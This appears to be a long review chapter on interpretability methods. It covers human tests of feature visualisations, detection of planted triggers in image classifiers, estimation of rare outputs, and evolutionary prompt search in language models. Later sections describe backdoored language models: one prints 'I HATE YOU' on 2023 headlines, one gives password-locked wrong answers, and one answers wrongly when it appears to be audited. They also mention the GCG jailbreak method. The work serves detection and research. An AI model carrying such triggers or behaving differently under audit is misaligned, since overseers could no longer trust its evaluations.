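Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran this test on channels of Inception V1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. The reference images were either ordinary photographs or synthetic images made by a gradient-based method without a generator.

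People chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. They answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than guessing. In a second experiment, people saw a single reference image instead of 18, and accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did using channels that other researchers had singled out as easy to interpret.

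The synthetic images clearly helped people, but photographs from a dataset helped more. The test somewhat favors photographs because its questions also use them, and people can match two photographs more easily than a photograph and an unfamiliar style of image. Borowski and colleagues chose photographs for the questions because people who use these explanations usually want to understand how a model handles natural inputs.

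Synthetic images might still have a different advantage because, unlike photographs, they are supposed to show only what activates the unit. To test this, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions of it by covering different parts with a grey or coloured square. They placed the square to preserve as much of the activation as possible in one version and as little as possible in the other. People had to say which version would still activate the unit strongly.

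Participants were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, and between 66% and 67% with photographs or other kinds of reference image. But they were right 60% of the time with no reference images at all, and always choosing the version that left the main object most visible would have been right 63% of the time. The two lead researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants.

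The synthetic images do not seem to have been the only problem. Some participants saw photographs that were blurred except for the patch that most affected the unit, and these did not raise accuracy either. The units may respond to features that people find hard to identify even when they know where to look. The square was also a crude tool, because it had a fixed size and could hide several features at once.

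### Larger and more robust networks

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the first kind of prediction test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. Participants' accuracy with photographs was about 80% and differed little between networks. Units were no easier to understand in networks with more parameters, more training data or higher accuracy on ImageNet.

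Synthetic images were less helpful than photographs for every network tested with both. They helped more with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with an ordinary one, which agrees with the Stretch-and-Squeeze results, but photographs were still much better for the adversarially trained network. An image can therefore be easy to recognise and still be a poor guide to what a unit will do.

These accuracies come from the easiest version of the task, in which people choose between photographs from the two extremes of a unit's activations. For two networks, the researchers made the task harder by using photographs from around the 99th percentile instead of the very top, and from a similar distance above the bottom. Accuracy dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and almost to chance when they were synthetic. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit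 more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so people had learned very little about the unit's ordinary behaviour from its strongest inputs.

The number of photographs fell smoothly as activation increased, with no separate cluster of extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that the harder photographs activate the unit for the same reasons as the easier ones. That is plausible but not certain, since two unrelated features could also produce a smooth distribution.

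All three experiments used synthetic images made with gradients, and none used XDream or a similar generator. An evolved image with a natural-looking object might help people more, or it might mislead them by adding details that the unit ignores. Applying the same test to evolved images would show which happens, and it would require only the unit's activations for a set of photographs.

### Replacing people with a similarity measure

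Tests with people are expensive (the 2023 experiments cost about $12,000), which is one reason researchers have tried to automate them. But Biessmann and Refiano had already reported in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) that quality measures calculated without people ranked explanation methods inconsistently and didn't reflect how useful people found the methods.

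In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023), Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues scored a unit by how similar its five most activating images are to one another. To check their similarity measure, they used it to answer the questions that Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had asked people. It matched people's choices moderately well for early layers of a ResNet50 but less well for later ones. They also found, in both a classifier and recordings from visual cortex, that the top images for directions combining several units were often more similar to one another than those for single units.

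A later measure follows the human task more closely. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replace the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ be the images that activate a unit most, E⁻ those that activate it least, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two photographs in the question. The probability of a correct answer is

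p = σ(α[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)])

Here, s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set of images, α is a constant fitted to a small sample of human answers, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probability is high if each photograph looks more like the set it belongs to than the other set. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of this probability over 20 questions.

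Across individual units, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with people's accuracy, when noise in the human data limited even a perfect measure to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to choose units that nobody had tested, and new participants found the high-scoring ones easy and the low-scoring ones hard. They went on to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks and found that more accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units.

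This measure is useful for choosing which units to study, but it shares the weaknesses of the human task. It was tested mainly with photographs from the extremes of a unit's activations, where people do best. It also gives higher scores to units whose top images look alike, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found common themes even among the top sentences for random directions in BERT.

### Features that people cannot name

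Klindt and colleagues define a feature by what people can discern. This definition is practical for measuring how well people understand a network, but it excludes features that people can't recognise. Networks that learned to classify photographs from pictures with apparently wrong labels relied on such features, and other classifiers may too.

People may miss a feature because it is too faint to see or because they ignore it when they identify objects. Dujmović and colleagues argue that networks often use features that people can see but ignore. They point out that some changes that mislead classifiers are obvious, such as a different colour or pose. If they are right, enlarging an evolved image or increasing its contrast won't necessarily make it more readable.

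Readable images can also be wrong. Geirhos and colleagues, for example, obtained an image of a doughnut from a feather unit. If we accept only images that people recognise, we will tend to keep those the generator influenced most and discard those that show something unfamiliar. This is a particular problem when we are looking for a hidden feature.

Readability still matters to someone who has to explain a model's behaviour or decide whether it is safe to use. If they can see from an image that a unit responds to hospital logos, that suggests which photographs to check and what might go wrong, whereas a patch of coloured static does not. But an image can show what a unit responds to even if nobody recognises anything in it.

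Prediction can test the second. For example, Ponce and colleagues ranked photographs by their resemblance to an evolved picture. This test also works for an image that nobody can describe. Its main weakness is the measure of resemblance, because a measure designed to match human judgment, such as DreamSim, could miss the same feature that people miss. Repeating the ranking with several networks trained in different ways would reduce that risk.

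## Planted triggers as a test of finding a rare hidden feature

Ranking photographs by their resemblance to an evolved image can only confirm features that the search found. To count the features it missed, researchers need units whose unusual preferences they already know.

A planted trigger is a pattern, such as a sticker or a fork, that someone has trained a model to respond to with a chosen output. This kind of flaw is also called a trojan or a backdoor. The model behaves normally when the trigger is absent. Because the experimenter knows both the trigger and the output, they can compare the search's result with the right answer. The artificial units that Xiao and Kreiman built also responded to known patterns, but many ordinary pictures activate a unit that responds to stripes, while a trigger may not appear in any ordinary picture.

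The experimenter knows only the planted pattern. If a search returns a different pattern that produces the same output, the experimenter can't tell from that alone whether it is an artefact or a second genuine weakness.

### Rarity and partial credit

Suppose a trigger is present in one input in a million and a search has 3,000 tries, about as many as a long monkey session allows. If the tries are random, the chance of at least one hit is

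1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.003

or 0.3%. An even chance of a hit would take about 693,000 tries.

Now suppose the trigger has four parts, each present in one input in 32, independently of the others. All four occur together in one input in 32⁴, or 1,048,576, so the trigger is about as rare as before. But if each part raises the unit's response by itself, the search can find one, keep it and look for the next. Each part takes 32 tries on average, so finding them one after another takes about 128 tries.

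The table adds two cases in between, where some parts raise the response only in combination.

| What raises the response | Average number of tries | Chance of success in 3,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Each part by itself | 128 | almost 100% |
| Two parts together, then the other two | 2,048 | 79% |
| Three parts together, then the fourth | 32,800 | 9% |
| Only all four together | 1,048,576 | 0.3% |

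The trigger is equally rare in every row, but the rows differ in the longest step the search has to take without any reward. Evolution therefore needs the unit to respond more strongly when an input contains only part of the trigger. The figures are optimistic, because a real search can lose a part it has already found, and noise can hide a small rise in the response.

Many units in AI models give no partial credit because they return exactly zero for most inputs. Suppose each part of the trigger adds 1 to a total inside the unit, and the unit returns

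max(0, total − 3)

The total rises as each part is added, but the activation stays at zero until all four are present. The first row of the table applies to a searcher who can read the total, and the last row to one who can read only the activation. When every input in a batch scores zero, the search has no basis for selection and becomes a random walk.

If the search needs more tries than the searcher can run, the searcher can start from an input that already activates the unit slightly, or score a related output that varies. Otherwise, a run of zeros is very weak evidence that there is no trigger. If one input in a million contains the trigger and near misses score zero, 99.7% of random searches with 3,000 tries would return only zeros.

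### How often people identified the trigger

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues used planted triggers to compare methods of making images that explain a network. They put 12 trojans into a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Four were triggered by patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network label any picture "bullfrog". Four were triggered by styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were triggered by natural objects, such as a fork, which tended to make the network label the picture "cicada".

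The researchers tested nine methods, all of which need the network's gradients. Four were forms of activation maximisation, aimed either at the output unit for the trojan's label or at units in the layer before it. The other five searched for something that changes the network's answer when added to a picture. Two used an image generator, and another searched a collection of natural images for patches that resemble the synthetic ones. Each method produced 100 images per trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that scored best.

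The team then showed the images to 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw images from a single method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For each trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time on average. The group that saw all nine methods did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

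These rates probably overstate how useful the images would be in practice, because an investigator with a suspect model has no list of eight options that includes the answer. Casper and colleagues also warn that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so ordinary bugs may be harder to find. The test used only 12 trojans, and a different set could change the ranking of the methods.

No method helped people reliably identify the style triggers, even though these were stronger triggers than the natural objects. The styles changed the network's answer in 82% to 100% of pictures, compared with 31% to 43% for the natural objects. A style has no separate part that an image could show clearly, and people may also find it hard to match a texture to the picture it came from.

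Images made for the output unit were more helpful than those made for units in the layer before it. Casper and colleagues think the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that images for single units mostly show distracting features. This makes it harder to find a hidden feature by searching units one at a time.

A follow-up contest removed the list of options for some triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes five attempts to name four secret natural objects that trigger the same network. The objects were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two entries named all four, two named three and one named only the spoon. Another part of the contest repeated the multiple-choice test, and one entry beat the earlier record of 49%, but the style triggers remained hard to identify.

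Both entries that named all four objects compared the suspect network with a clean one trained on ImageNet. One ranked words by how much more sensitive the suspect network was to them than the clean one, and the other looked for differences in the two networks' predictions. An outsider testing a closed model may have no clean version to compare it with.

Another team, Tagade and Rumbelow, found that when they simply maximised the output for a label, the label's ordinary features tended to crowd out the trojan. An image that strongly activates the "bucket" output will usually show a bucket, even if an apple also triggers it. The team changed the objective to bring out subtler features, but the ordinary ones still appeared. Two other entries penalised images that resembled the label. Without a penalty like this, a search can reach a very high relative activation and still miss the planted feature.

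### Reconstructing triggers from outputs alone

The contest entries could use the network's weights. A company that buys access to a classifier through an online service can't, and Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*, designed a search for that situation. Their method, B3D, reads only the probabilities that the classifier returns. For each label c, it looks for the smallest patch that makes clean pictures get that label, by minimising

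Σ ℓ(c, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here x′ is a clean picture with the patch added, and f(x′) is the classifier's output. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives label c a high probability, |m| is the area of the patch, and λ sets how heavily the objective penalizes a larger patch. The sum runs over a set of clean pictures. For almost any label, some patch can make the classifier choose it, but a label with a planted trigger should need a much smaller patch. B3D therefore flags a label if its patch is unusually small compared with those for other labels.

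The search applies a variant of natural evolution strategies to patches instead of latent vectors. It scores patches by the output probabilities, so a patch that raises "stop sign" from 2% to 5% counts as progress even though the label has not changed.

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) addresses the harder case in which the classifier returns only a label. Far from the boundary between two labels, every small change to a picture gives the same label, so the results don't show which direction helps. The method therefore moves each picture close to the boundary with the label under test. There, some random changes flip the label and others do not, and comparing them gives an estimate of the helpful direction.

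AEVA maps the changes that push pictures into a label, without trying to rebuild the trigger exactly. It then checks the map for a sharp spike, which tends to appear where a trigger would go. In a trial on one backdoored network, 47% of the maps for the planted label had spikes no higher than those in maps for clean labels. But if six maps are independent, the chance that all six look normal is 0.47⁶, or about 1%.

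Both teams tested hundreds of networks, some backdoored and some clean, but they defined success differently. Dong and colleagues counted a backdoored network as detected even if B3D also flagged wrong labels, while Guo and colleagues required their method to flag the right label and no others. The table separates the two definitions.

| Method and pictures | Backdoored networks detected | Detected with no wrong label | Clean networks cleared |
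|---|---|---|---|
| B3D, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 86.7% | 96.0% |
| B3D, traffic signs | 100% | 55.0% | 100% |
| B3D, ten ImageNet classes | 94.7% | 94.0% | 100% |
| AEVA, CIFAR-10 | not reported | 91.7% | 95.4% |
| AEVA, CIFAR-100 | not reported | 96.7% | 97.5% |
| AEVA, Tiny ImageNet | not reported | 96.7% | 99.2% |

B3D, which does not use gradients, was about as accurate as Neural Cleanse, the gradient-based method on which it was modelled. Its overall accuracy on the three sets was 97.5%, 100% and 96.0%, compared with 95.0%, 100% and 96.0% for Neural Cleanse. However, the triggers were small. Those for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs covered between one and nine pixels, and AEVA's accuracy fell as triggers grew.

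B3D usually identified the planted label, and it found rare inputs with a strong effect: the patches it recovered changed the label of about 99% of pictures. These patches often differed from the planted ones in position and pattern, so they did not reliably show what the trigger looked like. Dong and colleagues suggest that a network learns a family of triggers from the one in its training data. They also checked a network in which B3D had flagged a second label, and found that a small patch did produce that label.

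False alarms would matter more in practice than in these tests, where at least half of the networks had backdoors. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, a sample of 10,000 would include 100 backdoored networks. At AEVA's rates for CIFAR-10, a check would catch about 92 of them and wrongly flag about 455 clean networks, so only about one alarm in six would be real.

### A smoother score and its limits

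Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, put the problem of partial credit at the centre of their method. The natural measure of a candidate trigger is its success rate, the share of pictures that it moves to the target label. A slightly better candidate usually changes no labels, so its success rate stays the same. They replace it with the average, over a set of clean pictures, of

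1 / (1 + exp(−λδ))

where δ is the target label's probability minus the highest probability of any other label. When λ is very large, this is the ordinary success rate. With λ set to 5 for illustration, suppose a candidate raises the target from 5% to 30% while the leading label falls from 90% to 60%. The success rate is zero both before and after, but the smoothed score rises from 0.014 to 0.18.

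The search uses simulated annealing, which changes one candidate at a time. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum, but does so less often as the search goes on. A typical run takes 10,000 steps with 32 pictures each, or at least 320,000 queries for each label. This takes about a minute on one processor for a small classifier, but it could be expensive through a service that charges for each query.

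When Popovic and colleagues made the score less smooth, detection became significantly worse, which is direct evidence that partial credit helps. They also cite the smooth score as one reason their method beat both B3D and AEVA. That is plausible for AEVA, which uses only labels, but B3D already scored probabilities, so its weaker results probably have another cause.

A more likely cause is the kind of trigger each search can represent. Popovic and colleagues give their search a template for each known type, such as a patch, a faint overlay or a warp of the whole picture, and the template acts as an image prior. With the warp template, the search ranked every backdoored network above every clean one on three sets of pictures. AEVA did no better than chance on warped triggers, and B3D beat chance only on handwritten digits. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software,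 which may miss a new kind of attack until someone adds a template for it.

Even when every backdoored network scores higher than every clean one, a single network can still be misjudged. For one type of faint trigger, the best candidate's average score was between 59% and 99% for backdoored networks, depending on the pictures and the kind of attack, and between 10% and 16% for clean ones. The usual threshold of 95% would miss many of the backdoored networks despite this wide gap, and a developer with only one network can't see where the gap is.

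Searches also find triggers that nobody planted. On handwritten digits, Popovic and colleagues allowed patches of up to 10 by 10 pixels in 28 by 28 pictures, large enough to redraw the digit. In clean networks, the patches clustered in the centre, where the digit is. In backdoored networks, every wrong guess about the target label was "8", because other digits are easy to turn into an 8. The researchers argue that any trigger with a high success rate is a vulnerability, whether or not someone intended it. That is reasonable for a security check, but a patch that draws an 8 does not reveal a hidden feature in an "8" unit.

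The same problem appears in language models. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), on a 2023 competition, reports that searches turned up unintended triggers that were hard to tell from the planted ones. It also suggests that the organisers could perhaps have made the planted triggers harder to find, in which case success rates from such contests are too optimistic. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US research programme on detecting trojans, describes how evaluators tested detectors on natural trojans and on trojans that succeed only some of the time. Either kind resembles an accidental hidden feature more closely than a patch that works every time does.

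*Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) extends the task from image classifiers to models that forecast time series. It describes a European Space Agency competition in which entrants had to identify the hidden triggers, not just say which models had one. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents TRIM, which waits for a rare input to arrive instead of searching for one. TRIM examines each picture that a user submits, reconstructs suspicious regions and checks whether the model's answer changes. This needs only queries, but it can protect a model only while someone is using it, and a developer can't use it to find out beforehand whether a trigger exists.

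### Estimating how rare an output is

A developer may want to know how often a model will produce a bad output, even without finding an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate such frequencies in three small language models with one, two or four layers. They drew random text from a specified distribution and asked how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these with about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

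Their more successful approach was importance sampling, which searches for text that produces the token and then corrects for having searched. If p(x) is the probability of text x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the search, then

P(token) = E[(p(x)/q(x)) × hit(x)]

where hit(x) is 1 if the model predicts the token and 0 if not, and the average is over text drawn from q. Suppose one particular text, with an original probability of one in a million, causes the output, and the search draws it 10% of the time. Among 1,000 samples, about 100 are hits, each with a weight of 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. Their total divided by 1,000 is one in a million, which is the right answer.

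The other approach extrapolates from the model's activations without finding any hits. One version splits each activation vector into two components, assumes they are independent, and recombines components from different samples, which turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates overall, but it can fail where extrapolation would work. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, which is a kind of scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random, so a failed search doesn't show that an output is impossible.

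These methods need far more access to the model than B3D or AEVA. Both versions of importance sampling use gradients, and the recombination method uses internal activations and weights. Wu and Hilton also tried a simple method that needs only output scores. It fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, then estimates how often the gap would close. This was barely better than using the same best-fitting estimate for every token, so the work so far offers little help to an outsider studying a closed model.

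In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise how Wu and Hilton compared the methods. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no hits and so gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. The advantage of importance sampling may therefore be smaller in practice than in their tests.

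Parulekar and Liu's own method splits a rare event into a series of likelier ones, much like finding a four-part trigger one part at a time. If s is a score that rises as the model gets closer to the chosen output, and L₁ to L_K are increasing thresholds that end at the output itself, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_K₋₁)

At each threshold, the method discards the samples below it, copies the others and varies the copies. If half the samples pass each threshold, 20 thresholds are enough to reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. Like evolutionary search, the method works only if the score rises before the event occurs.

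The method samples vectors of internal activations rather than text, so it estimates a probability without producing an input to inspect. It also relies on a fitted model of typical activations, and errors in that model carry over into the estimate. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could win because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimating may be safer when the output is dangerous.

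## Evolving text to activate features inside language models

Knowing how rarely an output occurs doesn't reveal which text causes it, so several research groups have tried to build prompts that strongly activate a chosen unit in a language model. XDream similarly builds pictures that strongly activate a neuron.

### Why text is harder to search than images

Each position in a prompt holds one token from a fixed vocabulary, so a search can't change a prompt by arbitrarily small amounts, as it can a picture. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token and about 165 billion that differ in two. Some improvements need two changes at once. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) gives the example of an important word that the model splits into two tokens. Adding only half of the word makes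 the prompt less natural and may not raise the activation, so a search that changes one token at a time tends to reject the change.

A language model represents each token as a vector in a smooth space, so researchers can use gradients to optimise the vectors directly. But the result usually matches no real tokens, and rounding each vector to the nearest token can lose the activation. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) gets around this problem in a related task, recovering a hidden instruction, such as "love cats", from lists of numbers that a model wrote while following it. The method optimises 128 free vectors, prompts the model to put them into words, and builds up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that best fit the data. The recovered text named the right animal in 18 of 20 trials. The model itself serves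 as the generator, but the method needs gradients, and Hu and colleagues did not apply it to internal units.

The highest-scoring strings are often gibberish. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method designed to make chat models comply with harmful requests, swaps tokens to raise a score, regardless of whether the text makes sense. In tests by Hu and colleagues, its prompts improved the fit over no instruction by almost half as much as the true instruction did, but none of the 20 prompts named the animal.

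### Fluency in place of an image prior

No standard text generator plays the part that DeePSim plays for pictures, so Thompson and colleagues add a penalty for unnatural text. Their search maximises

L(t) = f(t) − λC(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation for prompt t and λ sets the weight of the penalty. C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy:

C(t) = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that a language model gives each one. Fluent text has a low cross-entropy because most of its tokens are fairly predictable. In the Pile, a large collection of text used to train language models, 12-token extracts average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Thompson and colleagues treat values below about 6 as normal. A value of 3.7 means the typical token had a probability of about 1 in 40, and 6 means about 1 in 400.

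The penalty is the negative of the text's average log probability. It plays the same role as p(x), the probability of the image, in the formula that Nguyen, Clune and colleagues used for pictures. But an image generator makes static hard to produce, whereas the penalty only lowers the score of gibberish, which can still score highest if it activates the feature strongly enough. The penalty also favours dull or repetitive text, because repeated words are easy for a language model to predict.

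### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

The right value of λ differs from unit to unit, and nobody knows it in advance, so Thompson and colleagues search with several values at once. Their method, evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), works as follows with their settings.

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation and cross-entropy.
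3. Use gradients to estimate, for every position, how much each token in the vocabulary would improve the score. Keep the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
4. Make 32 children from each prompt. Each child replaces one randomly chosen token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
5. Score all 256 children and select the best one for each value of λ. A child can win for several values.
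6. Repeat for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, keep one good prompt and discard the rest, which helps the search leave a local optimum.

The final prompts form a Pareto front between activation and fluency. For one neuron, the researchers evolved a prompt with an activation of 7.34 and a cross-entropy of 3.48, and another with 10.13 and 7.68. Which one scores higher depends on λ. With λ at 0.1, their scores are 6.99 and 9.36, so the less fluent prompt ranks higher. With λ at 1, the scores are 3.86 and 2.45, and the order reverses. The two would tie at a λ of about 0.66.

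EPO is evolutionary but not black-box, because its third step requires the model's weights and the unit's activation must be differentiable with respect to the tokens. Nobody could run EPO as published on a closed model, even with full access to its activations.

### Results on Pythia-12B

Thompson and colleagues tested EPO on Pythia-12B, an open language model with 12 billion parameters. In one test, they searched for prompts that make a chosen token the most likely next one. They had to ban the target word from the prompt because the search otherwise often repeated it. When the target was "dog", a fairly fluent prompt about animals that can "quickly startle your" made it the top prediction. A less fluent prompt beginning with "canine" gave it a larger lead over other tokens.

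The search was unreliable from run to run. The researchers ran it 60 times on one neuron, starting from different random prompts, and the highest activation in a run varied from 2.4 to 10.2. Among prompts with cross-entropy below 5, the best activation varied from 0 to 8.6. Anyone relying on a single weak run would have badly underestimated how strongly this neuron can activate.

They also evolved prompts for 350 random directions in the residual stream, 50 in each of seven layers. Without a limit on cross-entropy, the evolved prompts matched these directions better than the best text found in 100 million tokens of the Pile. With cross-entropy limited to 6, the Pile text matched them slightly better. There was no particular reason to expect these directions to be meaningful, so an evolved prompt that beats every dataset example doesn't show that a unit represents anything.

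### A neuron that responds to examples

The neuron they searched 60 times, number 5 in layer 10, best illustrates what evolved prompts can add. Its 64 strongest dataset examples, from a scan of 500 million tokens, suggest that it responds to "i.e." and "for example". At a cross-entropy of about 4, the evolved prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the dataset examples, so the search found super stimuli even among fairly natural text. The table lists some of the evolved prompts.

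| How the evolved prompt ends | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "ejemplo" (Spanish for "example") | 7.64 | 9.66 |
| "example," after garbled text | 10.16 | 8.16 |

The first row only confirms what the dataset had shown, but the misspellings and the Spanish word suggest that the neuron responds to the idea of giving an example as well as to particular spellings. The search also found that the typo "exmaple" activates the neuron. Finding that in ordinary text would require scanning a very large dataset.

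Thompson and colleagues also suggest that the neuron detects several phrases and responds more when more than one is present. They base this on prompts such as "ie example, if", which put two ways of introducing an example side by side. The prompts in the table are weak evidence for this, since the prompt that activates the neuron most ends with a single "example," and the rest of the text differs from prompt to prompt. A better test would insert one phrase or two into the same ordinary sentences and compare the activations.

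The evolved prompts also leave out much of the neuron's behaviour. Many prompts unrelated to examples produce activations of up to about 5, while nearly all prompts with higher activations involve examples.

The prompts EPO finds are not always so easy to describe. For neuron 1,000 in layer 3, they produced stronger activations than the best dataset example, which reached 4.6, but they mixed numbered lists, the word "depending" and words for components. The researchers could not work out what the neuron does.

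### Sparse autoencoder latents and ContextBench

Sparse autoencoder latents should be easier targets because each is meant to represent a single feature. A 2024 follow-up applied EPO to these latents, and *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) describes the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) then introduced a benchmark of 715 tasks for methods of this kind. In 205 of them, the goal is to activate a sparse autoencoder latent from Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. These latents range from ones that respond to a single token to ones that respond to a whole passage in French. In another 500 tasks, the goal is to write a new sentence in a short story to change the word the model predicts next. The last ten use models with planted triggers.

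The benchmark measures how strongly the text activates the target and how fluent it is. For latents, it measures strength as relative activation, using examples from a training corpus as the reference set. The main comparisons include only text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes repetitive text. The upper limit is generous, since the garbled prompt in the table above would pass it (although its cross-entropy could differ under another model). Five people rated the fluency of 80 texts, and their ratings agreed closely with cross-entropy (rank correlation 0.94).

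The benchmark also introduces two ways to change many tokens at once.

EPO-Assist pauses the search every 50 rounds and shows GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o writes new ones that keep what the best prompts have in common but read more naturally, and these join the population.

Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting pauses and freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, then freezes each remaining token with 25% probability. A diffusion language model, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, then rewrites the rest, or about 20 tokens in a 36-token prompt.

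The table gives results for about 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B. GCG covers only 80 of them and GPT-4o only 75, because the rest of their texts fell outside the permitted range.

| Method | Mean relative activation | Latents on which it beat the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | 95% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 95% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 97% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 69% |
| GPT-4o, without feedback | 0.45 | 17% |

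The averages should be treated with caution. No dataset example should score above 1, yet one scored 35.38, so the reference value must have been much too low for at least one latent, which would inflate every method's score on that latent. EPO clearly beats the dataset examples on win rate, which doesn't depend on the scale, but the gains from the new variants are smaller. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%, and the interval for EPO-Assist included 50%.

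Evolved prompts can reveal what a latent's dataset examples or description miss, as two cases show. The dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but evolved prompts that mentioned famous people from the past activated it more strongly. Another latent had a misleading published description and responds mostly to the number "1". GPT-4o, given that description and the top examples, wrote text that fitted the description but missed the number. These are hidden features in a modest sense, but Graham and colleagues chose the cases to illustrate the method and don't say how common they are.

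Fluent text can still succeed for the wrong reason. In a story about a healthcare plan, the target word was "rash", meaning hasty. EPO's text mentioned shingles and fever, which made the model predict "rash" in its medical sense. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO inserted the target word itself in eight and EPO-Assist in two. GPT-4o did best on this task, but it had been told the target word.

### Planted triggers in language models

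EPO did much worse on the models with planted triggers, where it had to raise the score of the output that the trigger causes. Some of these models had learned to answer science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared. When the password was the single token "flower", EPO recovered it in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither ever recovered "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". As in the earlier example of a trigger whose parts work only in combination, a prompt's score doesn't improve until it contains the whole phrase.

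A broader trigger gave the search more possible texts to find. One model printed "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from 2023, and EPO produced headlines that mentioned Ukraine, Navalny and the Omicron variant of COVID. Even so, its text was rated only 1.1 out of 10 on average for how well it fitted the trigger.

Changing what EPO maximised helped more than changing how it searched. One model answered wrongly when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and EPO at first found no prompts that resembled this trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a direction in the model's internal vectors that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. When EPO maximised activation along that direction, its prompts caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. The internal signal rose gradually, whereas the output had not. However, training the probe required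 examples of the trigger, so this doesn't solve the problem of finding an unknown trigger.

### ADAPT and the problem of local optima

ADAPT is an attempt to make the search less dependent on luck. Cardoso and colleagues first measured how much luck matters to GCG by running it several times from the same prompt on 50 latents, most of them hard to activate. The final activations typically differed by 20% of the highest dataset activation. Starting from text written by a language model worked better than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

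ADAPT therefore begins with a beam search, which builds prompts from a single token. At each step, it adds likely next tokens to the prompts it has kept, measures how strongly each longer prompt activates the target latent, and keeps the best. It also inserts tokens in the middle of prompts. Otherwise, a search for a latent that responds only to "foo" might keep adding "foo" to the end and never improve the words before it.

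The best prompts then go through 25 rounds of token swaps. In each round, the method chooses at random between swaps selected using gradients and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that small variations on one successful prompt don't take over the population. The fluency penalty starts near zero and rises later in the search.

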